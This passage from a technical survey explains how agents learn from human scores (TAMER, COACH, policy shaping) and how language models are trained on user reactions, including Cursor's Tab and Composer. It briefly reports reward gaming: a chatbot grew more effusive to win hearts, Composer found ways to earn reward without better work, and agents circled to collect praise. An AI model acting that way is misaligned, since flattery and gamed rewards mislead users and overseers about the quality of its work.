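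Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, removed the ending instead. When the robot reached the goal, the program moved it back to the start and let it keep counting future scores, so reaching the goal no longer cut off praise. In this version of the maze, with 107 trainers, robots with γ at 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, although the differences between the discount factors below 1 were small enough to be due to chance.

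The far-sighted robots had also learned something about the goal itself. Knox and Stone took the successfully trained robots and blocked the best route two squares short of the goal. Nine of the 19 robots with γ at 0.99 found another way round, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0.

This result complicates the argument for myopia. If adding up future scores did harm simply because trainers already count future consequences in each score, it should have done harm here too. The harm in the earlier experiments seems to have come from combining generous praise with a task that ends. Ignoring future scores, as TAMER does, is therefore a safe setting for such tasks, but its success doesn't prove that trainers take every long-run consequence into account.

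Far-sighted training worked partly because the maze had only 30 squares, so the program could recalculate all their values about 40 times between moves. In a larger task it would have to concentrate on situations close to the agent. Knox and Stone tested a program that did this in the same maze, and robots typically took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the original program. They suspected that praise was again the cause. Squares the program had never considered kept their initial value of zero, so the robot preferred the familiar squares where it had been praised.

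Knox and Stone then added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. When the task ended at the pit or the goal, the less thorough program produced more robots that fully succeeded than the thorough one did, probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits. They concluded that practical systems should stay myopic for now, and that far-sighted learning from scores still needed research.

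### Deep TAMER

TAMER's linear model needed someone to choose good features in advance, such as the number of holes in a Tetris board. This is impossible for many tasks in which the agent sees only a camera image or a screen. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The network's input was the two most recent screen images, a total of 51,200 pixel values. As in TAMER, the agent took the action with the highest predicted score, without considering what would happen afterward.

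A network that starts from raw pixels normally needs far more examples than one person can provide, so Warnell and colleagues split the learning into two parts. Before involving a trainer, they collected images from a program playing at random and used them to train an autoencoder. This consists of an encoder network that compresses each input to 100 numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds the input from them as closely as it can. An accurate reconstruction requires the encoder to keep the main contents of the picture. The researchers then discarded the decoder, froze the encoder, and used the trainer's scores to train only a small network that took the 100 numbers and predicted a score for each of the game's four actions.

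Deep TAMER also reuses scores. It stores each one in a replay buffer, together with the steps it might refer to, and repeatedly samples from the buffer to update the network. Trainers gave a score about every 25 steps, and the program made a replay update every 10, so in 100 steps the network learned about four times from new scores and ten times from stored ones. A 15-minute session produced around 1,000 scores.

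The third change was to the loss. TAMER compares a score with the average prediction for all the steps that share the credit. Deep TAMER compares it with each step's prediction separately, and multiplies each squared error by an importance weight *w*, the probability that the trainer meant that step:

L = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Suppose a score of +1 applies equally to two steps, for which the model predicts 2 and 0. The predictions average 1, which matches the score, so TAMER makes no change. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the score separately. Each is off by 1, so it moves both towards +1. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what trainers mean, since people score individual actions.

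The weights depend on how long trainers take to respond. In Bowling, many waited two to four seconds after the throw to see how many pins fell. A weighting that treated every delay up to four seconds as equally likely worked better than the gamma curve from Knox and Stone's early work, though the comparison involved only nine trainers for one and eight for the other. The gamma curve did worse because it gives almost all the credit to the last couple of seconds before a score, so it mostly credited the seconds when the ball was already rolling.

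In the main study, nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving scores for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents finished better than their trainers, and the other three did about as well. Nine trainers also used the original TAMER on the same images, but its linear model learned nothing useful. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, also made no progress in 15 minutes. Earlier researchers had trained such algorithms for days and reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270.

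Bowling suits this method unusually well. Task reward arrives only after the ball has rolled down the lane, which makes learning hard for an ordinary algorithm, but a person can see at once whether a throw was good. Each throw also involves only a few decisions: where to stand, when to release the ball and whether to spin it. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game because human trainers' time was scarce. The 15-minute figure excludes the practice session and the training of the encoder, which needed images from a simulator.

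Deep TAMER is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. The original can only choose from a short list of actions, because it has to compare the predicted score of every one. A robot's joint can turn by any amount, so there is no list to compare. *CREW* (2024), which describes a platform for studying how people and AI agents work together, adds a second network that proposes an action directly. *GUIDE* (2024), on training agents with continuous real-time scores, uses a similar version as a baseline. Deep TAMER performed very poorly in later tests on simulated walking robots. In *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), its performance also dropped sharply when 30% of the trainer's scores were wrong.

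Replay may also give old scores too much influence. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as an agent improved, so they wanted recent scores to count for more than old ones. Deep TAMER keeps every score and draws from all of them throughout training. Praise for a clumsy throw in the first minute can still strengthen that throw in the fifteenth, when the trainer would no longer praise it. This may not matter much in such a short session, but over a longer one, the shifting standards that MacGlashan and colleagues found in their virtual-dog study could leave many of the stored scores out of date.

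## Updating the policy directly from the scores: COACH and policy shaping

TAMER's model predicts one score for each action in each situation, which suits a trainer who keeps the same standard throughout. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers whose standard rises as the agent improves. COACH uses each score to change the policy directly, without modeling the trainer, so an action becomes more probable if the trainer liked it and less probable if she didn't.

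Their evidence for a rising standard is a virtual-dog experiment. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and told each one that earlier training had left the dog "bad" (it crossed the forbidden squares), "alright" (it took the long safe route) or "good" (it took the shortest safe route). Participants scored every step of three walks on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that included scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats. The dog behaved as described on the first two walks and took the long safe route on the third. Participants gave these scores for the first step of the third walk.

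| Dog's first two walks | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The scores for the bad dog differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The step was the same in all three groups, so the difference must come from what participants believed about the dog. Some participants punished the step even when the dog was improving. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

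To see why this is a problem for TAMER, suppose a robot can choose among three exits with action values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. While it nearly always takes the worst exit, the value of its situation is about 0.2, so the middle exit has an advantage of +0.3. Once it nearly always takes the best exit, the value is about 0.8, so the middle exit's advantage is −0.3 and the best exit's advantage has dropped from +0.6 to about zero. A trainer whose scores follow the advantage will first praise the middle exit and later criticise it, and will stop praising the best exit once the robot nearly always takes it.

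No fixed function H(s, a) can produce those scores. A model fitted to all of them would average the praise and criticism of the middle exit to near zero, and would rate the best exit lower as the praise for it weakened. This is still a sensible way to teach, and MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysts recommend it to animal trainers, who learn to reward clumsy improvements and to gradually reduce the reward as good behaviour becomes a habit.

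The advantage doesn't exactly match the scores in the dog experiment, though. The alright dog always takes the long route, so its advantage is zero, and the formerly good dog should get the harshest scores. But participants scored the alright dog at least as harshly. They may also have been comparing the step with the best route, or losing patience with a dog that had ignored their scores for two walks.

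### From the advantage to an update

COACH takes its update from policy-gradient learning, a standard family of methods that adjust a policy's weights, θ, in whatever direction raises the expected return. The value of a state is the average of its action values, each weighted by how often the policy chooses that action. Shifting probability towards actions with high values therefore raises the return. In symbols, the best direction for the weights is the average, over the states the agent visits, of

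Σ ∇π(a|s) × Q(s, a), summed over the actions *a*

where ∇π(a|s) is the direction that makes action *a* more probable. The derivation then takes three steps.

1. By the rules of calculus, ∇π = π × ∇log π. The sum is therefore an average of Q(s, a) × ∇log π(a|s) over the actions the agent actually takes, and the agent can estimate it simply by acting.
2. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero. Subtracting the same number from every action value in a state leaves the average unchanged. Subtracting V(s) turns Q(s, a) into the advantage A(s, a).
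3. If the trainer's score *f* behaves like the advantage, it can take the advantage's place.

The result is the COACH update, with step size α:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇log π(a|s)

Many reinforcement learning programs estimate the advantage in this formula themselves. They train two models, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how good those actions are. In COACH the trainer is the critic, so the agent only has to learn the actor. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if her scores equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. But she can't see the policy's probabilities, so she has to judge what is usual for the agent by watching it.

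Take a robot that chooses between a left and a right exit. Its policy keeps one number for each exit, called a logit, and converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

π(left) = e^z(left) / (e^z(left) + e^z(right))

Both logits start at 0, so each exit has a probability of 0.5. The robot goes left and the trainer gives +1. For the logits, ∇log π is 1 minus the probability of the chosen action, here +0.5, and minus the probability of the other action, here −0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the logits become

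- left: 0 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25
- right: 0 + 0.5 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.25

The probability of going left rises to about 0.62. A score of −1 would have lowered it to 0.38. If the robot goes left twice more and earns +1 each time, the probability rises to 0.71 and then 0.76. If the trainer gives no score, *f* is zero and the policy doesn't change, so she can stop praising a habit without weakening it.

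### Reaching back to earlier actions

This update applies to one action, but a score often concerns several. COACH therefore keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of recent gradients in which older ones gradually fade. At every step the program updates the trace *e*, and then uses it in place of the single gradient:

e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The decay factor λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a score applies in full to the latest action, at half strength to the one before and at a quarter strength to the one before that. If λ is 0, only the latest action counts. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program counts back a fixed number of steps, so the "latest" action is the one she was probably watching when she decided to press the key.

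MacGlashan and colleagues used two traces to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements about thirty times a second. The trainer, one of the researchers, held a game controller with buttons for −1, +1 and +4. For −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999, and the share took nearly four minutes to halve.

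The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple, such as following the ball. For another, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away when it got close, and then taught it the same thing with the cylinder. With both objects in view, it went back and forth between them.

The trainer taught the last behaviour by luring, a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. Because the long trace barely faded in two minutes, that one score strengthened the whole sequence of turning towards the cylinder, driving up to it and stopping. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

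Using the same image features, TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the others. It couldn't credit a score to such a long sequence, and it tended to lose what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. The researchers reproduced this forgetting in a separate test. They rewarded a TAMER robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

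That makes sense given how TAMER learns. Suppose the model predicts a score of 5 for staying still and 4 for moving forward, and the trainer praises staying still with a +1. If the update moves the prediction halfway to the new score, the prediction for staying still falls to 3, and moving forward becomes the top-rated action. Under COACH, any positive score for staying still makes the agent more likely to stay still.

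The comparison favoured COACH in one respect, because the trainer knew how the algorithm worked and deliberately tapered the praise, which fits COACH's model of trainer behaviour but not TAMER's. The demonstration shows how well COACH can work with a skilled trainer, but provides little evidence of how well it works with ordinary ones.

### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot's policy was linear and relied on image features that the researchers had designed for the ball and the cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, by Arumugam and colleagues, introduced Deep COACH, which uses a neural network instead. They tested it in Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, a frozen encoder compressed each screen image, and the scores trained only a small network on top of it.

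Deep COACH also reuses old scores. The program stores each score in a window with up to ten of the steps that led to it, and each update draws 16 windows at random. Earlier versions of the policy chose the actions in these windows, so the program multiplies each step's gradient by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. If an action's probability has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25, the program halves its gradient.

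This adjusts for how often the agent now takes the action but leaves the score unchanged. Old praise can therefore go out of date, as it can in Deep TAMER, and this brings back some of the difficulty COACH was supposed to remove.

The other important change is an extra term in the update, called entropy regularisation, which keeps the agent responsive by pushing the action probabilities towards equality. The agent always takes its most probable action, because a trainer can't easily judge one that switches unpredictably between movements. If three actions have probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, one or two scores can change which one the agent takes, and the trainer sees the result immediately.

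Without this term, a policy can give one action so much probability that scores hardly change it. Suppose the robot at the two exits goes left with probability 0.99 and the trainer gives −1. Each logit moves by only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the probability falls to 0.9899. In Minecraft, Arumugam and colleagues sometimes saw the original COACH repeat a single action however often they punished that action. They suspected that this came from mapping a large input directly to a few actions, but the shrinking updates would make such repetition hard to correct whatever its cause.

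Two of the researchers trained the agents, with the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. In one task the agent had to find a gold block in the middle of a room, and in the other it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 scores. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably, while the original COACH, given the same compressed images, sometimes failed to reach it.

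Deep COACH did clearly better than Deep TAMER at training an agent to walk round the room. The Deep TAMER agent kept stopping, and sometimes alternated endlessly between turning left and right because successive scores covered overlapping stretches of behaviour. Agents trained with either method forgot parts of the task. The Deep COACH agent occasionally cut across the room but nearly always corrected itself, whereas some Deep TAMER agents never recovered. The task also illustrates the appeal of human scores, because an agent given a simple task reward for being in a corner would stay in one corner for ever.

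These tests were small, with five runs of the first task and three of the second. In the first task, the trainers gave far more punishment than praise at the start. But the *Sophie's Kitchen* and Tetris studies found that ordinary trainers mostly give praise. Constant praise for mediocre actions could make a policy settle on them early. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with inexperienced trainers to later work.

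### Scores that mean something else

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared learning methods under different kinds of score, using a program in place of the trainer. The agent had to cross a small grid without entering a row of forbidden squares. They tested TAMER, COACH and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values from accumulated reward. They ran each combination of method and score type 99 times.

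| Scores given | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden squares | Learned well | Could fail | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| The same, plus +1 for each correct action | Went in circles to collect praise | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| The advantage of each action | Mostly poor, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, with 29% of runs never improving | Best |

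Each method did best with the scores it was built for, and only COACH, once it had a trace, did reasonably well with all three. But the advantages in the last row were exact because the program calculated them from the learner's own policy, and a person's estimates would be much rougher. The test also used a simplified version of TAMER that added up the scores for each action instead of fitting a prediction to them, so the full method may not fail in all the same ways.

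Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined the same question mathematically in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They considered a trainer who reports the immediate reward for an action, one who gives 1 when the action matches the policy she has in mind and 0 otherwise, and one who reports the advantage. They found that with the first two trainers, COACH converges but can settle on the wrong policy because its update leaves out the discount factor γ.

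In their example, one path gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while another gives 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. The first path has a discounted return of 4 + 10γ, so it is better only when γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and takes the first path whatever the value of γ. This matters less when γ is close to 1. Shah and colleagues also cite behavioural evidence that people don't usually give scores for immediate reward.

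Their remedy, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where *t* is the number of steps since the rollout began, and sets λ to 1 so that earlier actions get full credit for later scores. They prove that it converges for all three trainers. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, it did well with each of them, while TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and struggled with advantages. In long rollouts, however, E-COACH gives late scores little weight. With γ at 0.9, a score on step 50 has about 0.5% of the weight it would have had at the start.

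The proof for the trainer who gives 1 or 0 also assumes that scores continue forever, so that an agent that always acts correctly collects the most. In a task that ends, the positive circuits that Knox and Stone described can occur again. Suppose the door is two correct steps away and γ is 0.9. Walking to it earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Stepping away and back forever earns about 4.7, with 0 for each wrong step and 1 for each right one. Q-learning fell into this kind of loop in the earlier grid experiment. A trainer could avoid it by giving −1 for wrong steps, which would make the loop's total negative.

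### Policy shaping: scores as labels

*Policy shaping* treats a score as evidence about which action is right. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced an algorithm called Advise, which counts how often the trainer has labelled each action in each state "right" or "wrong". It also needs an estimate of C, the probability that any one of the trainer's labels is correct.

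Suppose she has labelled an action right *m* times and wrong *n* times. If the action is right, the probability of those labels is Cᵐ(1 − C)ⁿ. If it is wrong, the probability is (1 − C)ᵐCⁿ. Before seeing any labels, Advise gives both possibilities equal odds. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the action is right, which depends only on the difference Δ = m − n:

P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

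With an accuracy of 0.8 and three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.98. With an accuracy of 0.6, it is only 0.77. At 0.5, the trainer is guessing, and the result stays at 0.5 no matter how many labels she gives.

The formula treats each label as independent evidence, but Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that someone who misjudges an action once is likely to misjudge it again. If a trainer with an accuracy of 0.8 repeats her first judgment of a move every time she sees it, her second and third "right" labels add no evidence, and the probability that the move is right should stay near 0.8 instead of rising to 0.98.

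If only one action in a state can be right, labels for one action are also evidence about the others. For example, if a junction has two corridors, the short one with a Δ of 2 and the long one with a Δ of −1, and the accuracy is 0.8, the odds that the short corridor is right are (0.8 / 0.2) to the power 2 − (−1), or 64 to 1.

Advise combines the trainer's labels with task reward. The agent learns from the environment in the usual way, which gives it a second set of probabilities. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products to add up to 1. If the short corridor has a probability of 0.4 based on task reward and 0.8 based on the labels, the products are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the short corridor and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the long one. The robot then takes the short corridor with probability 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. Where the trainer has given no labels,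 the label-based probabilities are equal, so the choice depends only on task reward.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on tiny versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program giving the labels. They compared it with methods that convert each label into points and use them to alter the reward or the choice of action. On a scale where 0 is learning without a teacher and 1 is the highest possible reward, Advise reached 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when every action got a correct label. The best alternative reached 0.58 and 0.16. When only half the actions got labels and 80% of those labels were correct, Advise scored 0.22 in Frogger, compared with 0.09 for the best alternative. In Pac-Man, however, Advise scored 0.13 and an alternative scored 0.25.

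Advise's practical advantage is that it has one setting to choose, while the competing methods each needed several. When the researchers moved to a larger Frogger board without changing those settings, Advise still helped but the other methods no longer did.

When the true accuracy was 0.8 but the program set C to 0.55, the agent learned little more than it would have without a teacher. Setting C to 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but it is risky when labels are rare, because a single mistaken "wrong" label can rule out the best action until a "right" label cancels it.

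Advise keeps a separate count for every state, which also limits it to small environments. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network to estimate from binary feedback whether an action is right, so that feedback in one state can carry over to similar states. In simulations, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

### Policy shaping with people

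Cederborg and colleagues tested Advise's approach with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". The program assumed the volunteers were right 70% of the time and used their labels to guide a new agent through 1,000 games on each of two boards. The researchers expected people to do worse than a simulated teacher built from a policy that always won. The agent's average scores were as follows.

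| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with neutral instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as bad | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers did better than the simulated teacher because they recognised several ways of winning. The simulated teacher accepted only its own way and marked other good moves as wrong. A stricter version of Advise, which assumes that only one action per state is right, would have caused a similar problem, but Cederborg and colleagues used the version that judges each action separately.

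People gave no label about 30% of the time, so the researchers also tried counting silence as approval or as criticism. Counting it as approval worked better, even for volunteers who had been told that silence would count as bad. That doesn't prove that silent people were satisfied, because the recorded games were much better than random play, and labelling every move in them "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad".

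A more serious limitation is that nobody in this study trained a learning agent. The volunteers labeled fixed recordings, so their standards couldn't shift in response to an agent's progress. The study shows that people can label actions usefully, but not whether their labels would keep the same meaning during training.

### Choosing an interpretation

*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) summarises how the three methods interpret a score. TAMER treats it as Q*, the return an action would lead to if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. COACH treats it as the advantage, and policy shaping treats it as a label for whether the action is right.

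The choice matters most when the trainer changes her mind. Suppose she praises a robot five times for taking the middle exit, then starts criticising that choice once the robot has found the best exit. Under COACH, her first "bad" immediately makes the middle exit less likely. TAMER's predicted score for the middle exit also starts to fall, but may still be the highest for a while. Advise has a Δ of 5 after the praise, so with an accuracy of 0.8 it puts the probability that the middle exit is right at 0.999. One "bad" lowers this only to 0.996, and it takes five in total to bring it down to 0.5. This slow response is an advantage if the trainer never changes her standard but often presses the wrong key.

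*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists a proof of local convergence for COACH and no formal guarantee for policy shaping. But COACH's proof assumes that the scores follow the advantage, and it doesn't guarantee the best policy for a separate task reward.

In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues note that the meaning of a score can vary with the task, the trainer and her instructions, and suggest that future systems could infer it during training. Metz and colleagues recommend measuring scores throughout training to see whether they depend on the current policy. A designer could test this by showing the trainer the same recorded clip early and late in a session. If she praises it the first time and criticises it the second, her scores are relative to the agent's progress, and COACH is the better match.

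| Method | What it takes "good" to mean | When that is a fair assumption | What a wrong choice looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on scores | A reward to accumulate | The trainer scores immediate results and leaves later ones to the agent | The agent circles or delays finishing to collect more praise |
| TAMER | The action is good, with its consequences included | The trainer keeps one standard and one scale | The agent drops a good habit after fainter praise, or needs the same lesson again |
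| COACH | The action was better than the agent's usual behaviour | The trainer rewards improvement and tapers her praise | Steady praise for a mediocre action makes it so likely that later criticism barely changes it |
| Advise | The action is right, with a known chance of error | The trainer can recognise right actions and her standard doesn't move | Early praise for a passable action outweighs later criticism, or a wrong accuracy setting makes the agent ignore good labels or trust bad ones |

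## Training language models on their users' reactions

The same loop can train a language model while people use it. The action is the model's output, such as an answer, a suggested line of code or an edit to a file, and the state is the text the model had as input. The user presses thumbs-up, accepts the suggestion, keeps the edit or sends an annoyed reply. The developer's software converts this reaction into a number and updates the model to make similar outputs more or less likely.

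The trainer's situation has changed more than the mathematics. People who trained TAMER and COACH agents watched one agent for a few minutes and could see whether their scores had any effect. A popular product has a huge number of trainers, each of whom reacts to a tiny share of the outputs, usually without thinking about training. The developer has to infer what these users wanted from their brief reactions.

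### Explicit and inferred scores

Users rarely give explicit scores such as a thumbs-up. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the hearts that people can put on its chatbot's responses. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the million examples they used to train a reward model. They then trained the chatbot further on that model's predictions. The chatbot received more hearts, but partly because its tone became more effusive.

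Users gave the hearts deliberately, although Han and colleagues call them "implicit" signals. They had to infer the other label, so they counted every response without a heart as 0, whether the user disliked it, was happy with it or had never discovered the heart button.

Most scores from products are inferred in this way, and a reaction may not mean what the developer assumes.

| Reaction | Usual interpretation | Another possible reason |
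|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | It was right | It was close enough to fix by hand |
| Ignoring a suggestion | It was wrong | The user was looking at something else |
| Keeping an edit | It was good | Nobody has checked it yet |
| Asking again in other words | The answer failed | The user has changed her mind |
| "Thanks" | The task succeeded | The user is being polite |

Training on users' reactions requires a rule for what to do when a user doesn't react. TAMER skipped these cases, but a code suggestion that nobody accepts has still interrupted the programmer. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source training system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 11 seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it, the system has already counted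 it as rejected.

### Cursor's code-completion model

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion that she can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs every time she types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day across all users. In September 2025 Cursor released a version trained on whether people accepted its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the method.

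The model has to learn when to suggest nothing. Often the code so far doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, and then any suggestion is likely to be a distraction. If an accepted suggestion earned 1 and a rejected one 0, showing something would never cost anything, and the model would learn to interrupt constantly. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their solution with three rewards:

- 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts
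- −0.25 for one that she rejects
- 0 for showing nothing

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15, so showing it is better than showing nothing. At 20%, the expected reward is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so showing nothing is better. The break-even point is 25%. A developer who wanted a threshold of 40% would set the rewards to 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection.

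One alternative is to leave the completion model unchanged and filter its suggestions. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that GitHub's Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15% on a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor instead adjusts the completion model with a policy gradient, the kind of update COACH uses. The model never has to output an estimate of *p*. Training makes it more likely to offer suggestions where people tend to accept them and to stay silent elsewhere.

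These three numbers are a simplification. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code to make more suggestions. Without the adjustment for size, the reward favours trivial suggestions. A closing bracket that users accept 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.65, whereas a twenty-line function that they accept half the time has only 0.25. GitHub had a similar problem with the original Copilot, which it had optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company began to optimise for other measures too, including how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

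### Why the reactions have to be fresh

A policy-gradient update averages over the actions that the current policy takes, so it needs data collected with that policy (on-policy data). Suppose that in a given situation the model suggests a long block of code 90% of the time and a single line 10% of the time. Users dislike the block, and training reverses the proportions. The stored reactions are still mostly about the block, although the model now usually suggests the single line.

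If the developer reweighted the old reactions, as Deep COACH does with old scores, each reaction to the single line would count 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times, even if it was an accidental key press. Reweighting also cannot show how people would react to a suggestion that the old model never made.

Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and uses them for the next update. In 2025 each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Most developers at the time trained on fixed datasets or on judgements from paid labellers, and released a new model every few months.

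The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and that the gain was almost entirely in fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would again accept about 30, but rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether anything else changed between the two models, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement.

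### Training a coding agent in use

Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues published in March 2026, describes a cycle of about five hours:

1. Collect billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from people's sessions with the current version.
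2. Convert the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Update all the model's weights.
4. Run the new version on a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers, to check that it hasn't become worse at anything important.
5. Release it and start again.

The fourth step matters because an update that improves the average reaction can still damage a skill that few users needed while the data was being collected. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the data comes from the version that Cursor is updating. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

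The rewards are noisy even when the data is fresh, so each update needs a large batch. A programmer may delete a good edit because her plans have changed, or keep a bad one because she hasn't run the code. If users kept 80% of the old version's edits and 81.8% of the new version's, Cursor would need more than 8,000 edits from each version for the difference to be three times its standard error, and a single update probably has a much smaller effect.

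Cursor also ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5 in which only some users got the version trained this way. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains on a model that was already well trained. The first two measures are close to the reactions Composer learns from, so they are stronger evidence of more favourable reactions than of better code. Composer also learned ways to earn reward without doing better work, which Cursor had to correct.

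Reactions from live users supplement other training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated sessions, where the model attempts the same problem several times and the program compares the attempts. Jackson and colleagues argue that the computer is easy to simulate but the person giving it instructions is not, and live training avoids having to simulate that person. By December 2026, Cursor had moved on to Composer 2.5 and renamed its editor Grok Build, and its *Composer* page still listed real-time training among its methods.

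The five-hour cycle depends on short tasks. Users currently react within an hour of most edits. If agents start working alone for several hours at a time, reactions will be rarer, but Jackson and colleagues expect each one to be clearer because the user will be judging finished work.

Programmers also leave behind the code they ended up with, which is more informative than a score. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a completion model on this code at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Their software records the text on either side of the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the programmer has finished working in that gap, the software collects the code there, and another language model trims it to the length of a sensible suggestion. The completion model then learns to produce the trimmed code directly. Users accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7%.

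Training a model on the user's own version of the work is closer to learning from demonstrations than from scores, and it only works when the user completes the job herself. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical information and gets a poor answer doesn't usually write a better one.

### OpenClaw-RL: scores and hints from the next message

In a conversation, the user's next message is often the closest equivalent to finished code. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains an assistant on these messages while people use it. They tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer.

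A second language model, the judge, scores each response +1, 0 or −1 based on the response and the message that follows it. A response followed by "That worked" should get +1, and one followed by a repeat of the same request should get −1. The judge can score a response several times, in which case the program takes the majority score. Each request gets only one response, so the program has no alternatives to compare it with. It uses the score directly as the advantage, as COACH does with a trainer's score.

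The judge also checks whether the message contains a correction. If it does, the judge rewrites the correction as a short hint, such as "check the file before editing it". The program adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely the model would have been to produce each token of its old response if it had seen the hint. For each token the signal is

log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without it)

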